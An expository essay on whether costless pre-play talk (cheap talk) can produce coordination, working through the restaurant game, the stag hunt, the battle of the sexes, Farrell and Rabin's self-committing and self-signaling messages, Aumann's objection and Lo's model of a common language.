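# Whether costless talk before play can create coordination without a shared language

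## Coordination games, costless messages and the two obstacles to talk

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In game theory, cheap talk means messages that players send before they act. These messages are costless and non-binding, and they affect payoffs only by changing what the players do. Two colleagues who agree by phone where to have dinner are using cheap talk, and so is a firm that hints to a rival, "You cut your output and I'll cut mine." Economists have long disagreed about how much cheap talk can achieve. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, wrote that some economists asked why anyone would tell the truth when lying is costless, while others assumed that people who can talk will reach the best outcome they could sustain. Farrell and Rabin thought both views were wrong.

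The disagreement is widest over whether talk helps strangers coordinate. A sound that one person uses for "yes" may be noise to another, so two people who have never agreed on what their messages mean may gain little by exchanging them. Two small games show the difficulties.

### Two games

Both are coordination games, meaning that they have several equilibria and each player does best by matching what the other does. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone.

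In an example from Farrell and Rabin, Susan and Roberto work in the same building and want to eat together tonight. Their town has three equally good eateries (the original example has a fourth, worse one by the railway station), and each of them drives separately to one. If they arrive at the same place, each gets a payoff of 3, which measures how much they value the result. Otherwise each gets 0. Meeting at any of the three is an equilibrium. If Roberto is going to Eatery 2, for example, Susan gets 3 by going there and 0 by going anywhere else, and the same holds for him.

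This is a pure coordination game, meaning that the players' payoffs are identical and depend only on whether their choices match. If Susan and Roberto have nothing else to guide them, they can only pick an eatery at random, so they meet one time in three and get an average payoff of 1.

People usually have more than chance to guide them. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would look for a friend in New York if they had forgotten to name a place, and the most common answer was Grand Central Station. Game theorists call such an answer a focal point. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), a paper on artificial agents that have to cooperate without having trained together, traces focal points to outside features and labels that mean something to both players because they share a context. Without that context, two players have to pick at random.

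The other game, the stag hunt, goes back to a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* in which each member of a hunting party must decide whether to help catch a stag or go after smaller game alone. The version below uses payoffs that the game theorist Robert Aumann published in 1990 and Farrell and Rabin's names for the hunters. Artemis's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbit |
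|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbit** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Again there is more than one equilibrium. If Calliope hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by joining her and 8 by going after rabbits, so she joins. If Calliope hunts rabbit, Artemis gets 7 by doing the same and 0 by waiting alone for a stag, so she hunts rabbit too. Stag-stag is the efficient equilibrium, the one that pays every player more than any other equilibrium does. (The restaurant game has no such equilibrium, since three of them tie.)

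Hunting stag is also the riskier choice. Let *p* be the probability, in Artemis's eyes, that Calliope will hunt stag. Hunting stag then pays Artemis 9*p* on average, because she gets nothing when Calliope lets her down. Hunting rabbit pays 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), which comes to 7 + *p*. Stag is at least as good as rabbit only if

9*p* ≥ 7 + *p*, that is, *p* ≥ 7/8.

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000), an experiment on this game with the payoffs multiplied by ten, gives the same threshold. A hunter who is 80 per cent sure that her partner will hunt stag should still hunt rabbits. If she has no idea and gives each possibility a half, she expects 4.5 from stag and 7.5 from rabbit in the original payoffs. Rabbit-rabbit is therefore the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in a symmetric two-action game is the equilibrium whose action is best against a partner equally likely to take either action.

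The same conclusion follows from comparing what a player loses by deviating alone from each equilibrium, a method van Damme and Carlsson (1993) use in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*. A player who deviates from stag-stag loses 1 (getting 8 instead of 9), and a player who deviates from rabbit-rabbit loses 7 (getting 0 instead of 7). In a two-player game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses. Here that is rabbit-rabbit, with a product of 49 compared with 1 for stag-stag.

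Their own stag hunt differs from Aumann's in one detail. Its safe action gives the same payoff whatever the partner does, so a player who has chosen safety has no stake in the partner's choice. In Aumann's game, a rabbit hunter gets 8 if the partner hunts stag and 7 if the partner also hunts rabbits, because then the two compete. The extra point gives her a reason to mislead the partner into hunting stag.

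### Adding a round of talk

Letting the players talk gives either game two stages. In the first, one or both players send a message from a set of possible messages. In the second, they choose their actions as before, and the payoffs depend only on those actions. A strategy now consists of a message to send and a rule that assigns an action to each message the player might receive. Suppose that only Artemis speaks and that she has two messages to choose from. Calliope then has four possible rules. She can hunt stag whatever she hears, hunt rabbit whatever she hears, hunt stag after the first message and rabbit after the second, or do the reverse.

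Two of those four rules ignore the talk, and because they are always available, adding messages never removes an equilibrium. Take the equilibrium in which both hunt rabbit. Suppose Artemis tosses a coin to choose her message and then hunts rabbit, while Calliope hunts rabbit whatever she hears. Artemis gains nothing by changing her message, since Calliope ignores it, and hunting stag would give her 0 instead of 7. Calliope gains nothing by listening, since a message chosen by coin toss carries no information about what Artemis will do. Neither can do better alone, so this is still an equilibrium when messages are added.

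The construction works for any equilibrium of any game. Every cheap-talk game therefore has what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, in which players send messages at random and ignore them. Anderlini (1995), in *Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games*, uses a game with two equilibria, one paying each player 3 and the other paying each player 2. Players who can talk may still ignore the talk and play the worse equilibrium, even though neither has a motive to deceive. So the theory alone does not guarantee that talk helps. Agranov notes in *Communication in Games*, a survey of the field, that talk either leaves the set of equilibrium outcomes unchanged or enlarges it.

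Refinements, the tests game theorists use to rule out implausible equilibria, are little help in choosing between the two equilibria of the stag hunt. Van Damme and Carlsson point out that both are strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone is strictly worse off, and strict equilibria survive all the established refinements. Crawford (1998) explains in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that traditional refinements work entirely from payoffs, which cheap-talk messages do not directly affect. These refinements therefore cannot distinguish messages by their meaning.

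Because the messages don't affect payoffs, there is also a second set of equilibria. Suppose that Susan can say one of three words in the restaurant game. In one equilibrium, she picks a restaurant at random, says the word that goes with it and drives there, while Roberto hears the word and follows. Both get 3 every time. Three words can be paired with three restaurants in six ways, and each pairing gives an equally good equilibrium. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a job applicant says "swordfish" to tell a firm that her ability is high and "sauerkraut" to tell it that her ability is low. This works if the firm knows the code, as does a code in which she says "my ability is low" when it is high. They note in a footnote that the modern Greek for "yes" is "ne", which can confuse American visitors.

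Crawford calls multiplicity of this sort inessential, because the outcome is the same whichever code the players use. He calls the choice between a babbling equilibrium and an informative one essential, because it changes the outcome. Calling the choice of code inessential is fair when the players already share one, but between strangers that choice can matter a great deal. Suppose that Susan uses one of the six codes and Roberto, not knowing which, picks one of the six at random to interpret her words. On average one word in three leads them to the same place, so they do no better than if they had said nothing.

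### When a speaker has reason to be honest

A listener who understands the words still has to decide whether to rely on them. Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties that a statement of intent may have.

A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. If Susan says "I'm off to Eatery 2" and Roberto believes her, he goes there, so she wants to go there too. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true. Susan's message is also self-signaling, because if she were heading for Eatery 3, she would not want Roberto to think she was going to Eatery 2.

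Artemis's message "I will hunt stag" is self-committing. If Calliope believes it, she hunts stag, and Artemis then gets 9 by hunting stag and 8 by hunting rabbit. The message is not self-signaling, because even if Artemis had already decided to hunt rabbit, she would want Calliope to believe it. Artemis would then get 8 if Calliope hunted stag and 7 if Calliope hunted rabbit.

Some promises have neither property. In Farrell and Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, Susan and Roberto are partners in a joint enterprise. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Susan does better by slacking whatever Roberto does, so she would not keep a promise to work hard even if he believed it. She would also want him to believe it whether or not it was true, so her promise gives him no reason to expect hard work. The stag hunt is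 harder to judge because its promise has one of the two properties, and researchers have long disagreed about whether one is enough.

### Not understanding and not believing

Costless talk can fail because the listener doesn't understand the message (incomprehension) or understands it but doesn't believe it (incredulity). Farrell and Rabin illustrate the distinction with two hiring problems that differ in one payoff. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and a firm called Rayco must give her either a demanding job or an undemanding one. In the first problem, a low-ability Sally would be miserable in the demanding job and gets 0 from it. She has no reason to lie, so Rayco can fail to learn from "my ability is high" only if it does not take the words in their usual sense. In the second problem, the demanding job pays well and is hard to monitor, so a low-ability Sally gets 2 from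 it. She would claim high ability whether or not it was true, so Rayco has no reason to believe her even though it understands her.

Farrell and Rabin's case for talk assumes that the players share a rich language, so the only remaining obstacle is that they may not believe each other's messages. But if meaning is itself a convention, a regularity people follow because they expect others to follow it when another would have worked as well, we still need to explain how two strangers came to share a language.

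The two example games separate the obstacles. In the restaurant game nobody gains from lying, so incredulity hardly arises, but incomprehension can be total. If Susan says "blip", Roberto may be certain that she is sincere and wants to meet him, and still have no idea where to go. Her motives don't help him, because she would be equally happy at any of the three restaurants. The restaurants differ only by name, and Susan and Roberto have no shared names for them.

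Models of coordination often give players shared names for the actions without much comment. *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions* (2017) excludes communication on the ground that players who could talk would simply agree on a winning plan, which makes the game trivial. This assumes they have words for the plan. Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz (2026), in *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks*, study people who want to match their neighbours in a choice between two equivalent actions. Players who treat the two actions alike and cannot talk have to choose each with probability one half. If everyone can hear from everyone, they can match perfectly by having a leader draw an action at random and send its name to the others, who follow. However, the model's alphabet includes the two actions as letters, so every player starts out with the same names for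 them.

In the stag hunt, the players don't need names for the actions because the payoffs already distinguish them. Two hunters who know the table can both pick out "the one that pays 9 if we both do it". If Artemis makes an unfamiliar noise before the hunt, Calliope can ask herself what a partner in that position would want to propose, and stag is an obvious guess. The guess could be wrong, but she has something to reason from, and Roberto doesn't. Her main problem is deciding whether to believe the message once she has guessed its meaning. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) have a listener in this game infer, "He would say that anyway".

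Calliope must be at least 7/8 sure that her partner will hunt stag before she will do so herself. Suppose that before any talk she thinks her partner equally likely to be set on stag or on rabbit, and that everyone set on stag announces stag. If everyone set on rabbit also announces stag, the announcement leaves her estimate at one half. For the announcement to raise it to 7/8, no more than one in seven of the rabbit hunters can falsely announce stag, though each of them would gain a point if doing so persuaded her to hunt stag.

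## The case that talk works when words are understood

The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin defended cheap talk in a series of papers between 1987 and 1996. They argued that people who share a language can use it to coordinate when the speaker has no reason to lie, and that babbling is not a realistic prediction for such people.

### The rich-language assumption

Since every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, Farrell and Rabin first had to explain why people don't babble. They argue that a listener starts from the usual meaning of a sentence and then asks why the speaker would want him to believe it. In the hiring problem where Sally gains nothing by lying, babbling requires Rayco to treat "my ability is high" as noise, although it understands the sentence and knows that she has no motive to deceive. Farrell and Rabin call this absurd. They rely on introspection and expect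 almost everyone to agree on reflection. They have no proof, because a perfectly rational listener can ignore everything he hears.

This position, known as the rich-language assumption, is that the players share a language before the game starts and the speaker can say whatever she needs to in it. Talk can then fail because the listener doesn't believe the speaker, but not because he doesn't understand her.

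The assumption does not always favour the equilibrium with the most communication. In another of Farrell and Rabin's hiring games, Sally knows which of two jobs is worth doing. Rayco can hire her for Job 1, for Job 2, or as a manager who chooses the job herself. Sally gets 3 as a manager, 2 in the right job and 1 in the wrong one. Rayco gets 3 from a manager, 5 from the right job and −2 from the wrong one. In one equilibrium, Sally reveals the right job and Rayco hires her to do it.

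However, Sally would do better by saying, "I won't tell you before you hire me as manager." If Rayco understands this and still thinks the two tasks equally likely, it expects an average payoff of 1.5 from hiring her for either job. It expects 3 from hiring her as manager, so it does that. The revealing equilibrium survives only if Rayco interprets anything Sally might say, including a refusal to answer, as the name of a task. People who share English can say "no comment" and be understood, so Farrell and Rabin reject this equilibrium for the same reason they reject babbling. Farrell developed this reasoning into a formal test, but he and Rabin concede that exactly how to implement it is problematic.

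### One speaker in the restaurant game

The full version of Susan and Roberto's game includes the fourth eatery, the Grand Empire. If they meet there, each gets 1. If only one of them goes there, that person gets −2 and the other gets 0. Meeting at any of the three good eateries still gives each of them 3.

Suppose that only Susan speaks, and she says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." Roberto knows what the words mean. To decide whether to believe them, he asks three questions:

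1. If Susan is going to Eatery 2, does she want me to think so?
2. If she is going somewhere else, might she want me to think she is going to Eatery 2?
3. If she thinks I believe her, will she want to go to Eatery 2?

The answers are yes, no and yes. The first two make the message self-signaling, and the third makes it self-committing. Rayco doesn't need to ask anything like question 3 when Sally talks about her ability, because her ability stays the same whatever Rayco believes. But Susan's plans can change depending on what she thinks Roberto believes.

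Farrell and Rabin then also assume it is common knowledge that listeners believe messages with both properties. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Under this condition, each player gets 3 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the players' strategies remain in equilibrium from every later point in the game, including after unexpected messages.

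Susan can guarantee herself 3 by naming a good restaurant, because Roberto will believe her and go there. No outcome gives her more than 3. If an equilibrium gave her less, she would gain by naming a good restaurant, which contradicts its being an equilibrium. She therefore gets exactly 3 in every equilibrium. That happens only if the two of them always meet at a good restaurant, so Roberto gets 3 as well.

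Roberto would also believe "I'm off to the Grand Empire", which passes the same three tests, but Susan avoids saying it because it would bring her only 1. Credible messages let her choose among equilibria, and she picks one she likes best. The added condition rules out babbling because it doesn't let Roberto ignore a credible message. Rationality alone would let him ignore it, so the result depends entirely on the condition.

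Farrell suggested in 1988 that self-commitment alone is enough, which would lead the hunters in the stag hunt to choose stag. Aumann disputed this, and Pei-yu Lo's formal analysis (2007) left both actions possible.

Schlag and Vida (2020), in *Believing When Credible*, build the listener's trust into a more general model. The speaker first chooses a language, which divides her possible actions into groups, and then names one group. A language is credible if there is an equilibrium in which she uses it truthfully and the listener believes every message in it. The listener believes her whenever she chooses a credible language. In the restaurant game, Susan can choose the language that names each restaurant separately and then name a good one.

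Schlag and Vida show that the speaker gets her favourite equilibrium if it involves no randomising and there is another equilibrium without randomising in which each player chooses a different action than in her favourite. But they also describe a game in which talk may not help even though the players' interests coincide. The equilibria in that game share actions, so the speaker cannot truthfully say that she does not intend to play the best one. Since every message in a credible language must be believable, the only credible language there conveys nothing.

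### Talk compared with focal points

Farrell and Rabin were surprised at how much attention game theorists gave to Schelling's focal points, because people with a small coordination problem can usually just talk. They also thought that talking gives better results. Suppose Susan and Roberto grew up in the town and both know that people who forgot to arrange a place meet at the Grand Empire. If they can't talk, they meet there and get a payoff of 1 each. That payoff is certain, but it is no higher than the average they would get by each picking one of the three good eateries at random. If Susan can say one sentence to Roberto first, they get 3 each.

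They add that existing focal points seldom suit the occasion, and question how convenient Grand Central Station at noon would be for Schelling's New York visitors. Focal points can also complement talk. *Focal Points in Pre-Game Communication*, which builds on Rabin's work, models players who negotiate over only the equilibria that stand out to them, and explores how this can make the outcome more efficient.

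### Two speakers

When both players talk, their messages can conflict. If Susan says "Eatery 2" while Roberto says "Eatery 3", each message is credible by itself, but together they don't tell the players where to meet. Farrell and Rabin compare this to the "sidewalk shuffle" of two pedestrians trying to get past each other. In a pure coordination game, more talk solves the problem. If each player names one of the three good eateries at random in every round, they agree in any given round with probability 1/3. The chance that they still have not agreed after ten rounds is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2 per cent.

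Additional talk helps less when the players want different things. In the battle of the sexes game, Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together, but Pat prefers the opera and Chris prefers a prize fight. Pat's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Chris goes to the opera | Chris goes to the fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Pat goes to the opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Pat goes to the fight** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

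Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied firms in a similar position, deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. He found that talk achieves partial coordination but cannot make it complete if there is even slight conflict. Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, set out his two main assumptions. The first is that players who cannot talk play the symmetric equilibrium, in which each randomises in the same way between insisting on their favourite outcome and giving way. The second is that players whose announcements are compatible carry them out.

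Without talk, Pat and Chris each go to their own favourite with probability 2/3. Pat then expects 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 from the opera and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 from the fight, so neither choice is better, and the same is true for Chris. They meet with probability 4/9, and each gets 2/3 on average.

With one round of talk, both players announce a plan, and each insists on their favourite with probability *q*. If the announcements clash, they play as they would have without talk, which is worth 2/3 to each. Insisting is worth 2(1 − *q*) + (2/3)*q* and giving way is worth *q* + (2/3)(1 − *q*). These are equal when *q* = 4/5, and each player then gets 14/15, or about 0.93. Each extra round repeats the calculation with the new value in place of 2/3.

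| Rounds of talk | Chance that each insists in the first round | Average payoff | Chance that they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (no talk) | 0.67 | 44% |
| One | 80% | 0.93 | 62% |
| Two | 94% | 0.996 | 66% |
| Many | close to 100% | close to 1 | close to 67% |

More rounds of talk raise the payoff, but they also make each player more stubborn at the start, because a player can give way later. However long they talk, the players fail to meet about one time in three. If they always met and each venue were equally likely, their average payoff would be 1.5.

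Farrell and Rabin point out that one round of talk could achieve this if each player says "odd" or "even", and they go to the opera when the words match and to the fight when they differ. Neither player can gain by switching words, since the other's word is random. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people would do this, because each would more naturally argue for their own favourite. They concede that when nobody knows who is in charge of the conversation, a rigid social convention may serve the players better than talk.

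In *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, Rabin (1994) found a limit to these losses. He rejected the claims that talk always leads to an equilibrium of the game and that it always leads to an efficient one. But he showed that if the players talk for long enough, in every equilibrium each gets at least the payoff of their worst Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium. (An equilibrium is Pareto-efficient if no other equilibrium makes one player better off without making the other worse off.) For Pat, this minimum is 1, the payoff from going to the fight with Chris. Farrell and Rabin explain that the worst a player can do is give up and say, "You choose." In the restaurant game, the minimum is 3, the most that anyone can get.

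Later work gives a more favourable result for players with conflicting preferences. *Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (Heller and Kuzmics, 2020) considers players who each know only their own preferences. In the equilibria that would survive renegotiation, the players always coordinate, and they choose the outcome they both prefer whenever there is one. They tell each other which outcome they prefer but not how strongly. The size of the loss from conflict therefore depends on which equilibria a theorist considers plausible.

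Ellingsen and Östling object to Farrell and Rabin's assumptions about beliefs. In later papers, Farrell and Rabin assume only that players who cannot talk choose something they could justify if everyone were known to be rational. In the battle of the sexes, this permits every outcome, so there is no baseline for measuring the benefit of talk. In other games, the assumption makes talk unnecessary. In one of Ellingsen and Östling's examples, a cautious player can take a safe 10 or try for 11 and risk getting 0. She gets 11 if she takes the risk and her partner chooses sensibly, and the sensible choice is the partner's best whatever she does. If she is certain that her partner is rational, she doesn't need a promise. Ellingsen and Östling think a promise matters because she has doubts.

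A level-k model drops the assumption of certainty. Some people expect others to act at random, others expect to meet people of that kind, and so on. If people also tell the truth when lying gains them nothing, talk always leads to the best equilibrium in two-player games of common interest, provided both players reason at least two steps ahead. *Let's talk it over* applies level-k reasoning to Farrell's and Rabin's models. It partly supports their assumptions about how players use language, but also suggests that the "agreements" in those models fall short of a full meeting of minds.

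### Conversation without a time limit

In *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection*, Jamison (2020) lets the players talk for as long as they like. They begin with a shared forecast of what each of them will do, which might come from social convention or a focal point. In every round, each player announces an action. Credible announcements shift the forecast slightly, and others have no effect. At the start, any self-committing announcement is credible. Later, an announcement must be a best response either to the current forecast of the other player's behaviour or to the average of the other player's credible announcements so far. Either player can erase their own record and start again.

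Suppose the forecast is that Susan and Roberto will both go to the Grand Empire. Susan can still announce Eatery 2, because that announcement is self-committing. If Roberto announces it too, each announcement is a best response to the other, so they can keep repeating it until the forecast changes. If he doesn't, she can try again or go to the Grand Empire, and she loses nothing because only the final choice of restaurant affects payoffs. A way of talking that never tries for Eatery 2, the better outcome, is therefore weakly dominated, meaning that some other way never does worse and sometimes does better.

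Jamison shows that if the conversation settles down, it does so at a Nash equilibrium or arbitrarily close to one. If the players also avoid weakly dominated ways of talking, the outcome is efficient. This conclusion is stronger than Rabin's, but it depends on stronger assumptions. Jamison assumes that the conversation has no final round, which makes it different from even a very long one that must end. He also assumes that players cannot ignore a credible announcement, which rules out babbling.

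Jamison's argument requires announcements to already have a meaning. If a player announces "action L", everyone understands that this means L and not R, even if they doubt that the player will do it. Jamison says the players share enough history or culture to understand one another in a situation they have never faced before.

### The language comes first

Farrell and Rabin reject the idea that Rayco would most naturally ignore what Sally says about her ability. Nothing intrinsic connects the noises she makes with it, but real people don't treat familiar words as if they had no meaning. This argument applies to Sally and Rayco, who both speak English, but not to two players with no words in common, for whom ignoring the noises might still be the most natural outcome.

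Roberto's three questions all refer to Eatery 2, so he cannot ask them about a word he doesn't understand. In Schlag and Vida's model, the speaker chooses a language, but both players can already identify the actions its messages describe. Longer conversations don't help either, because Susan and Roberto can tell that they have agreed only if they use the same names for the eateries. These models assume that the players already understand each other and do not explain how they came to do so.

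## Aumann's objection: a promise the speaker would make either way

Suppose that Artemis and Calliope both speak English, so Calliope understands "I will hunt stag". Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), a chapter in a volume honouring Jacques Drèze, that she would still learn nothing from it. His objection concerns whether Calliope should believe the words, so a shared language doesn't answer it.

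### The argument

What Artemis wants Calliope to do doesn't depend on her own plan. These are her payoffs for each plan:

| Artemis's plan | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbit | Artemis's gain if Calliope switches to stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| **Rabbit** | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The gain is positive in both rows, so if saying "I will hunt stag" has any chance of moving Calliope towards stag, Artemis should say it whatever she plans to do. Calliope can read the same table, so she can conclude from the promise only that Artemis would like her to hunt stag, which, as Clark and colleagues point out, both players already knew.

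Calliope's estimate of the chance that Artemis will hunt stag therefore does not change. She hunts stag if it is above 7/8 and rabbits if it is below, as she would have done without the conversation.

The same reasoning applies if both hunters speak and shake hands on a plan. Each would have agreed to hunt stag whatever she intended, so in Aumann's words, quoted by Charness, the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

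Aumann's argument depends on a rabbit hunter gaining from a successful lie, so it doesn't apply to van Damme and Carlsson's stag hunt, where she gains nothing from one.

Farrell and Rabin find the same problem in collusion between two firms. Suppose one firm proposes that each produce half of what a monopolist would, and that both return to their old output for good if either cheats. If the firms care enough about future profits, each does best to keep to the plan as long as the other does. But a firm that intends to cheat would also like its rival to accept, because it earns more while the rival holds back. The rival therefore can't tell from the proposal whether the firm means it. The rival could tell if the punishment pushed a cheat's profits far enough below what it would have earned without colluding.

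Aumann's argument also affected how theorists choose between equilibria. In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a general theory of equilibrium selection that ranked efficiency above risk dominance. They wrote that free communication might not be enough for players to reach the efficient equilibrium, so they made the preference for efficiency part of their definition of rationality. Clark and colleagues see Aumann's influence in that decision. By 1995, according to Charness, Harsanyi had reconsidered Aumann's arguments and chosen to use risk dominance alone. In the stag hunt, this changes the prediction from stag to rabbit.

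### What the promise lacks

Artemis's promise is self-committing, meaning she would keep it if Calliope believed it. Aumann's objection is that the promise is not self-signaling, because Artemis would want Calliope to believe it even if it were false.

Part of the confusion comes from Aumann's term "self-enforcing", which sounds like "self-committing". He calls an agreement self-enforcing if the players will keep it without outside enforcement. As the title of his chapter indicates, Aumann thought that not every agreement to play a Nash equilibrium has this property. Many theorists had thought that every such agreement did, because nobody gains by breaking it alone. But a player has reason to keep the agreement only if she expects her partner to keep it, and in the stag hunt, making the agreement gives her no new reason to expect that.

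In Farrell and Rabin's terms, then, Aumann thinks a promise must be both self-committing and self-signaling to support a self-enforcing agreement. Farrell and Rabin use these terms inconsistently. In discussing the battle of the sexes, they call the same kind of announcement "self-signaling and self-committing" and, a few lines later, "self-signaling and self-enforcing".

### Speaking first or deciding first

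Farrell knew of the objection before Aumann published it, and he replied in 1988. In a passage that Charness quotes, he found Aumann's criticism compelling if a player chooses his move before his message, but thought that "matters are rather unclear" if the player chooses his message first.

An earlier, 2015 version of Schlag and Vida's paper compares the speaker's payoffs to show why the order of choosing and speaking matters. Suppose Calliope will believe whatever Artemis says. If Artemis has already committed to hunting rabbits, she gets 8 by saying "stag" and 7 by saying "rabbit", so she lies. If she is still undecided, saying "rabbit" leads both to hunt rabbits, which gives her 7. Saying "stag" leads Calliope to hunt stag, and Artemis then does best by hunting stag too, which gives her 9. She therefore says "stag" and hunts stag.

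But Calliope cannot tell when Artemis made up her mind. A promise from a hunter who is still undecided sounds the same as one from a hunter who settled on rabbits the night before.

Even if Artemis speaks first, what she hunts still depends on whether she thinks Calliope believed her. She should hunt stag only if she is at least 7/8 sure that Calliope will. If she is less sure, she will say "stag" and then hunt rabbits, and Calliope, foreseeing this, has a reason not to believe her. Farrell's reply shows that the promise can work if both hunters expect it to, but not that they will expect it to. Charness takes a similar view, that Aumann's and Farrell's positions are both internally consistent and the answer depends on what the players believe.

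A 2013 model by Zultan, which Schlag and Vida discuss, splits the speaker into two selves, one choosing the message and the other the action. In equilibria where the message carries information, the hunters can reach stag-stag only if the message comes first. But Schlag and Vida point out that speaking first also allows a worse equilibrium. Suppose Artemis can say one of two words. After one, each hunter independently hunts stag with probability 7/8, and after the other, both hunt rabbits. Artemis picks the word that may lead to stag because it gives her an average payoff of 7.875 instead of 7. Calliope responds to what she hears, yet both hunt stag only 77 per cent of the time.

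### What a common language does by itself

Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, worked out how much a common language helps players coordinate if the listener doesn't have to believe anything. Suppose the speaker can say "opera" or "club". The listener has four possible rules: always go to the opera, always go to the club, take the words literally, or do the opposite of what they say. In a standard cheap-talk game, nothing distinguishes the literal rule from the opposite one, since swapping the two words turns each into the other.

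Lo represents a common language by removing the opposite rule and assuming that both players know this. The listener can still ignore the speaker, but if he responds to her words, he takes them in their usual sense. (If the speaker used a sarcastic tone that both players recognised, Lo notes, the literal rule would be the one to remove.)

She then repeatedly deletes weakly dominated strategies. A strategy survives a round only if it is a best response to some belief that gives each of the partner's remaining strategies a positive probability. A speaker who reasons this way must allow some chance that the listener is paying attention.

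**The battle of the sexes.** Lo's version has a club in place of the prize fight, with the same payoffs as before. Suppose that Pat, who prefers the opera, is the speaker. Her payoffs against Chris's three remaining rules are:

| Pat's strategy | Chris always goes to the opera | Chris always goes to the club | Chris takes her literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Says "opera", goes to the opera** | 2 | 0 | 2 |
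| **Says "club", goes to the opera** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Says "club", goes to the club** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Says "opera", goes to the club** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

1. Lo deletes both of Pat's dishonest strategies. If Pat is going to the opera, saying "opera" is never worse than saying "club", and it is better if Chris takes her literally. If she is going to the club, the same is true of saying "club".
2. Pat now always tells the truth, so Lo deletes both of the rules that ignore her. If Chris takes her literally, he gets 1 when she says "opera" and 2 when she says "club". If he always goes to one place, he does equally well when she happens to be there and gets 0 when she isn't.
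3. Pat knows that Chris will follow her words. She gets 2 by saying "opera" and going there, and 1 by saying "club" and going there, so Lo deletes the second strategy.

The only outcome left is that both go to the opera. Chris ends up believing Pat, although Lo never assumed that he would. This result depends on the common language. If Pat and Chris are strangers with no words in common, Chris might do the opposite of what Pat says. Saying "club" and then going to the opera is then sometimes Pat's best strategy, so no strategy can be deleted even in the first round.

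**The investment game.** Each player gets 2 if both invest and 0 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets −1 and the other gets 1. This is very close to Aumann's stag hunt. Subtracting 7 from every payoff in the stag hunt, which changes nobody's incentives, gives 2, 1, 0 and −7, so the only difference is how much a player loses by acting alone. The speaker's payoffs are:

| Speaker's strategy | Listener always invests | Listener never invests | Listener takes her literally |
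|---|---|---|---|
| **Says "invest" and invests** | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| **Says "not" and invests** | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| **Says "invest" and doesn't** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Says "not" and doesn't** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

1. Lo deletes both strategies in which the speaker says "not". Whatever the speaker plans to do, saying "invest" is never worse, and it is better if the listener takes her literally.
2. There is nothing more to delete. The listener knows that he will hear "invest", and the speaker may or may not mean it. If he invests, he gets 2 or −1, and if he doesn't, he gets 1 or 0, so neither choice is always at least as good as the other. The speaker faces the same comparison.

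All four combinations of actions are still possible, including the two in which one player invests alone. Risk doesn't explain this, because a player here should invest if the partner is at least 50 per cent likely to, which makes neither equilibrium riskier than the other. The deletions are the same with Aumann's own payoffs. A hunter who is set on rabbits gets 8, 7 and 8 against the three rules if she says "stag", and 8, 7 and 7 if she says "rabbit".

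Lo extends both results to games with more actions. If the game is self-committing and self-signaling throughout, the speaker gets the best payoff she could have obtained by publicly committing to an action in advance. If the game is self-committing but the speaker's preferences about the listener's action don't depend on her own, talk doesn't rule out anything rational players might have done without it.

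Some games lie between these extremes. In another of Lo's examples, a couple can go to the opera, go to the club or stay at home. The listener wants to be at the same venue as the speaker, but the speaker wants to be at the other one, so Lo finds that talk cannot settle which venue to choose. But the speaker wants the listener to go out only if she is going out herself, so the listener can rely on the message "Let's go out tonight." Three rounds of deletion eliminate staying at home, and each player gets at least 2 instead of the 1 they would get at home.

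### A speaker who will never invest

Sandeep Baliga and Stephen Morris had already formalised the objection in 2002 by modelling the would-be liar as a specific type of player. Lo summarises their leading example, another investment game. If both players invest, each gets 10 + *x*. If only one does, the investor gets −90 and the other gets *x*. If neither does, both get 0. The speaker may have low or high costs, and only she knows which. High costs reduce her payoff from investing by 20, so a high-cost speaker never invests.

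The listener gains 10 by investing if the speaker also invests, and loses 90 if she doesn't. He should therefore invest only if he is at least 90 per cent sure that she will. The value of *x* affects whether a high-cost speaker tells the truth, but not this calculation.

- If *x* is −1, a high-cost speaker loses a point when the listener invests, so she is happy to admit that her costs are high. There is an equilibrium in which each kind of speaker says what she is. Both players invest if her costs are low, and neither does if they are high.
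- If *x* is 1, a high-cost speaker gains a point when the listener invests, so she claims to have low costs. Baliga and Morris prove that there is then no equilibrium in which the outcome depends on the speaker's costs.

In the second case, if the chance of high costs is above 1/10, nobody invests, even when the speaker's costs are low and both players would gain from investing. If it is below 1/10, either both players invest or neither does, and talk doesn't determine which.

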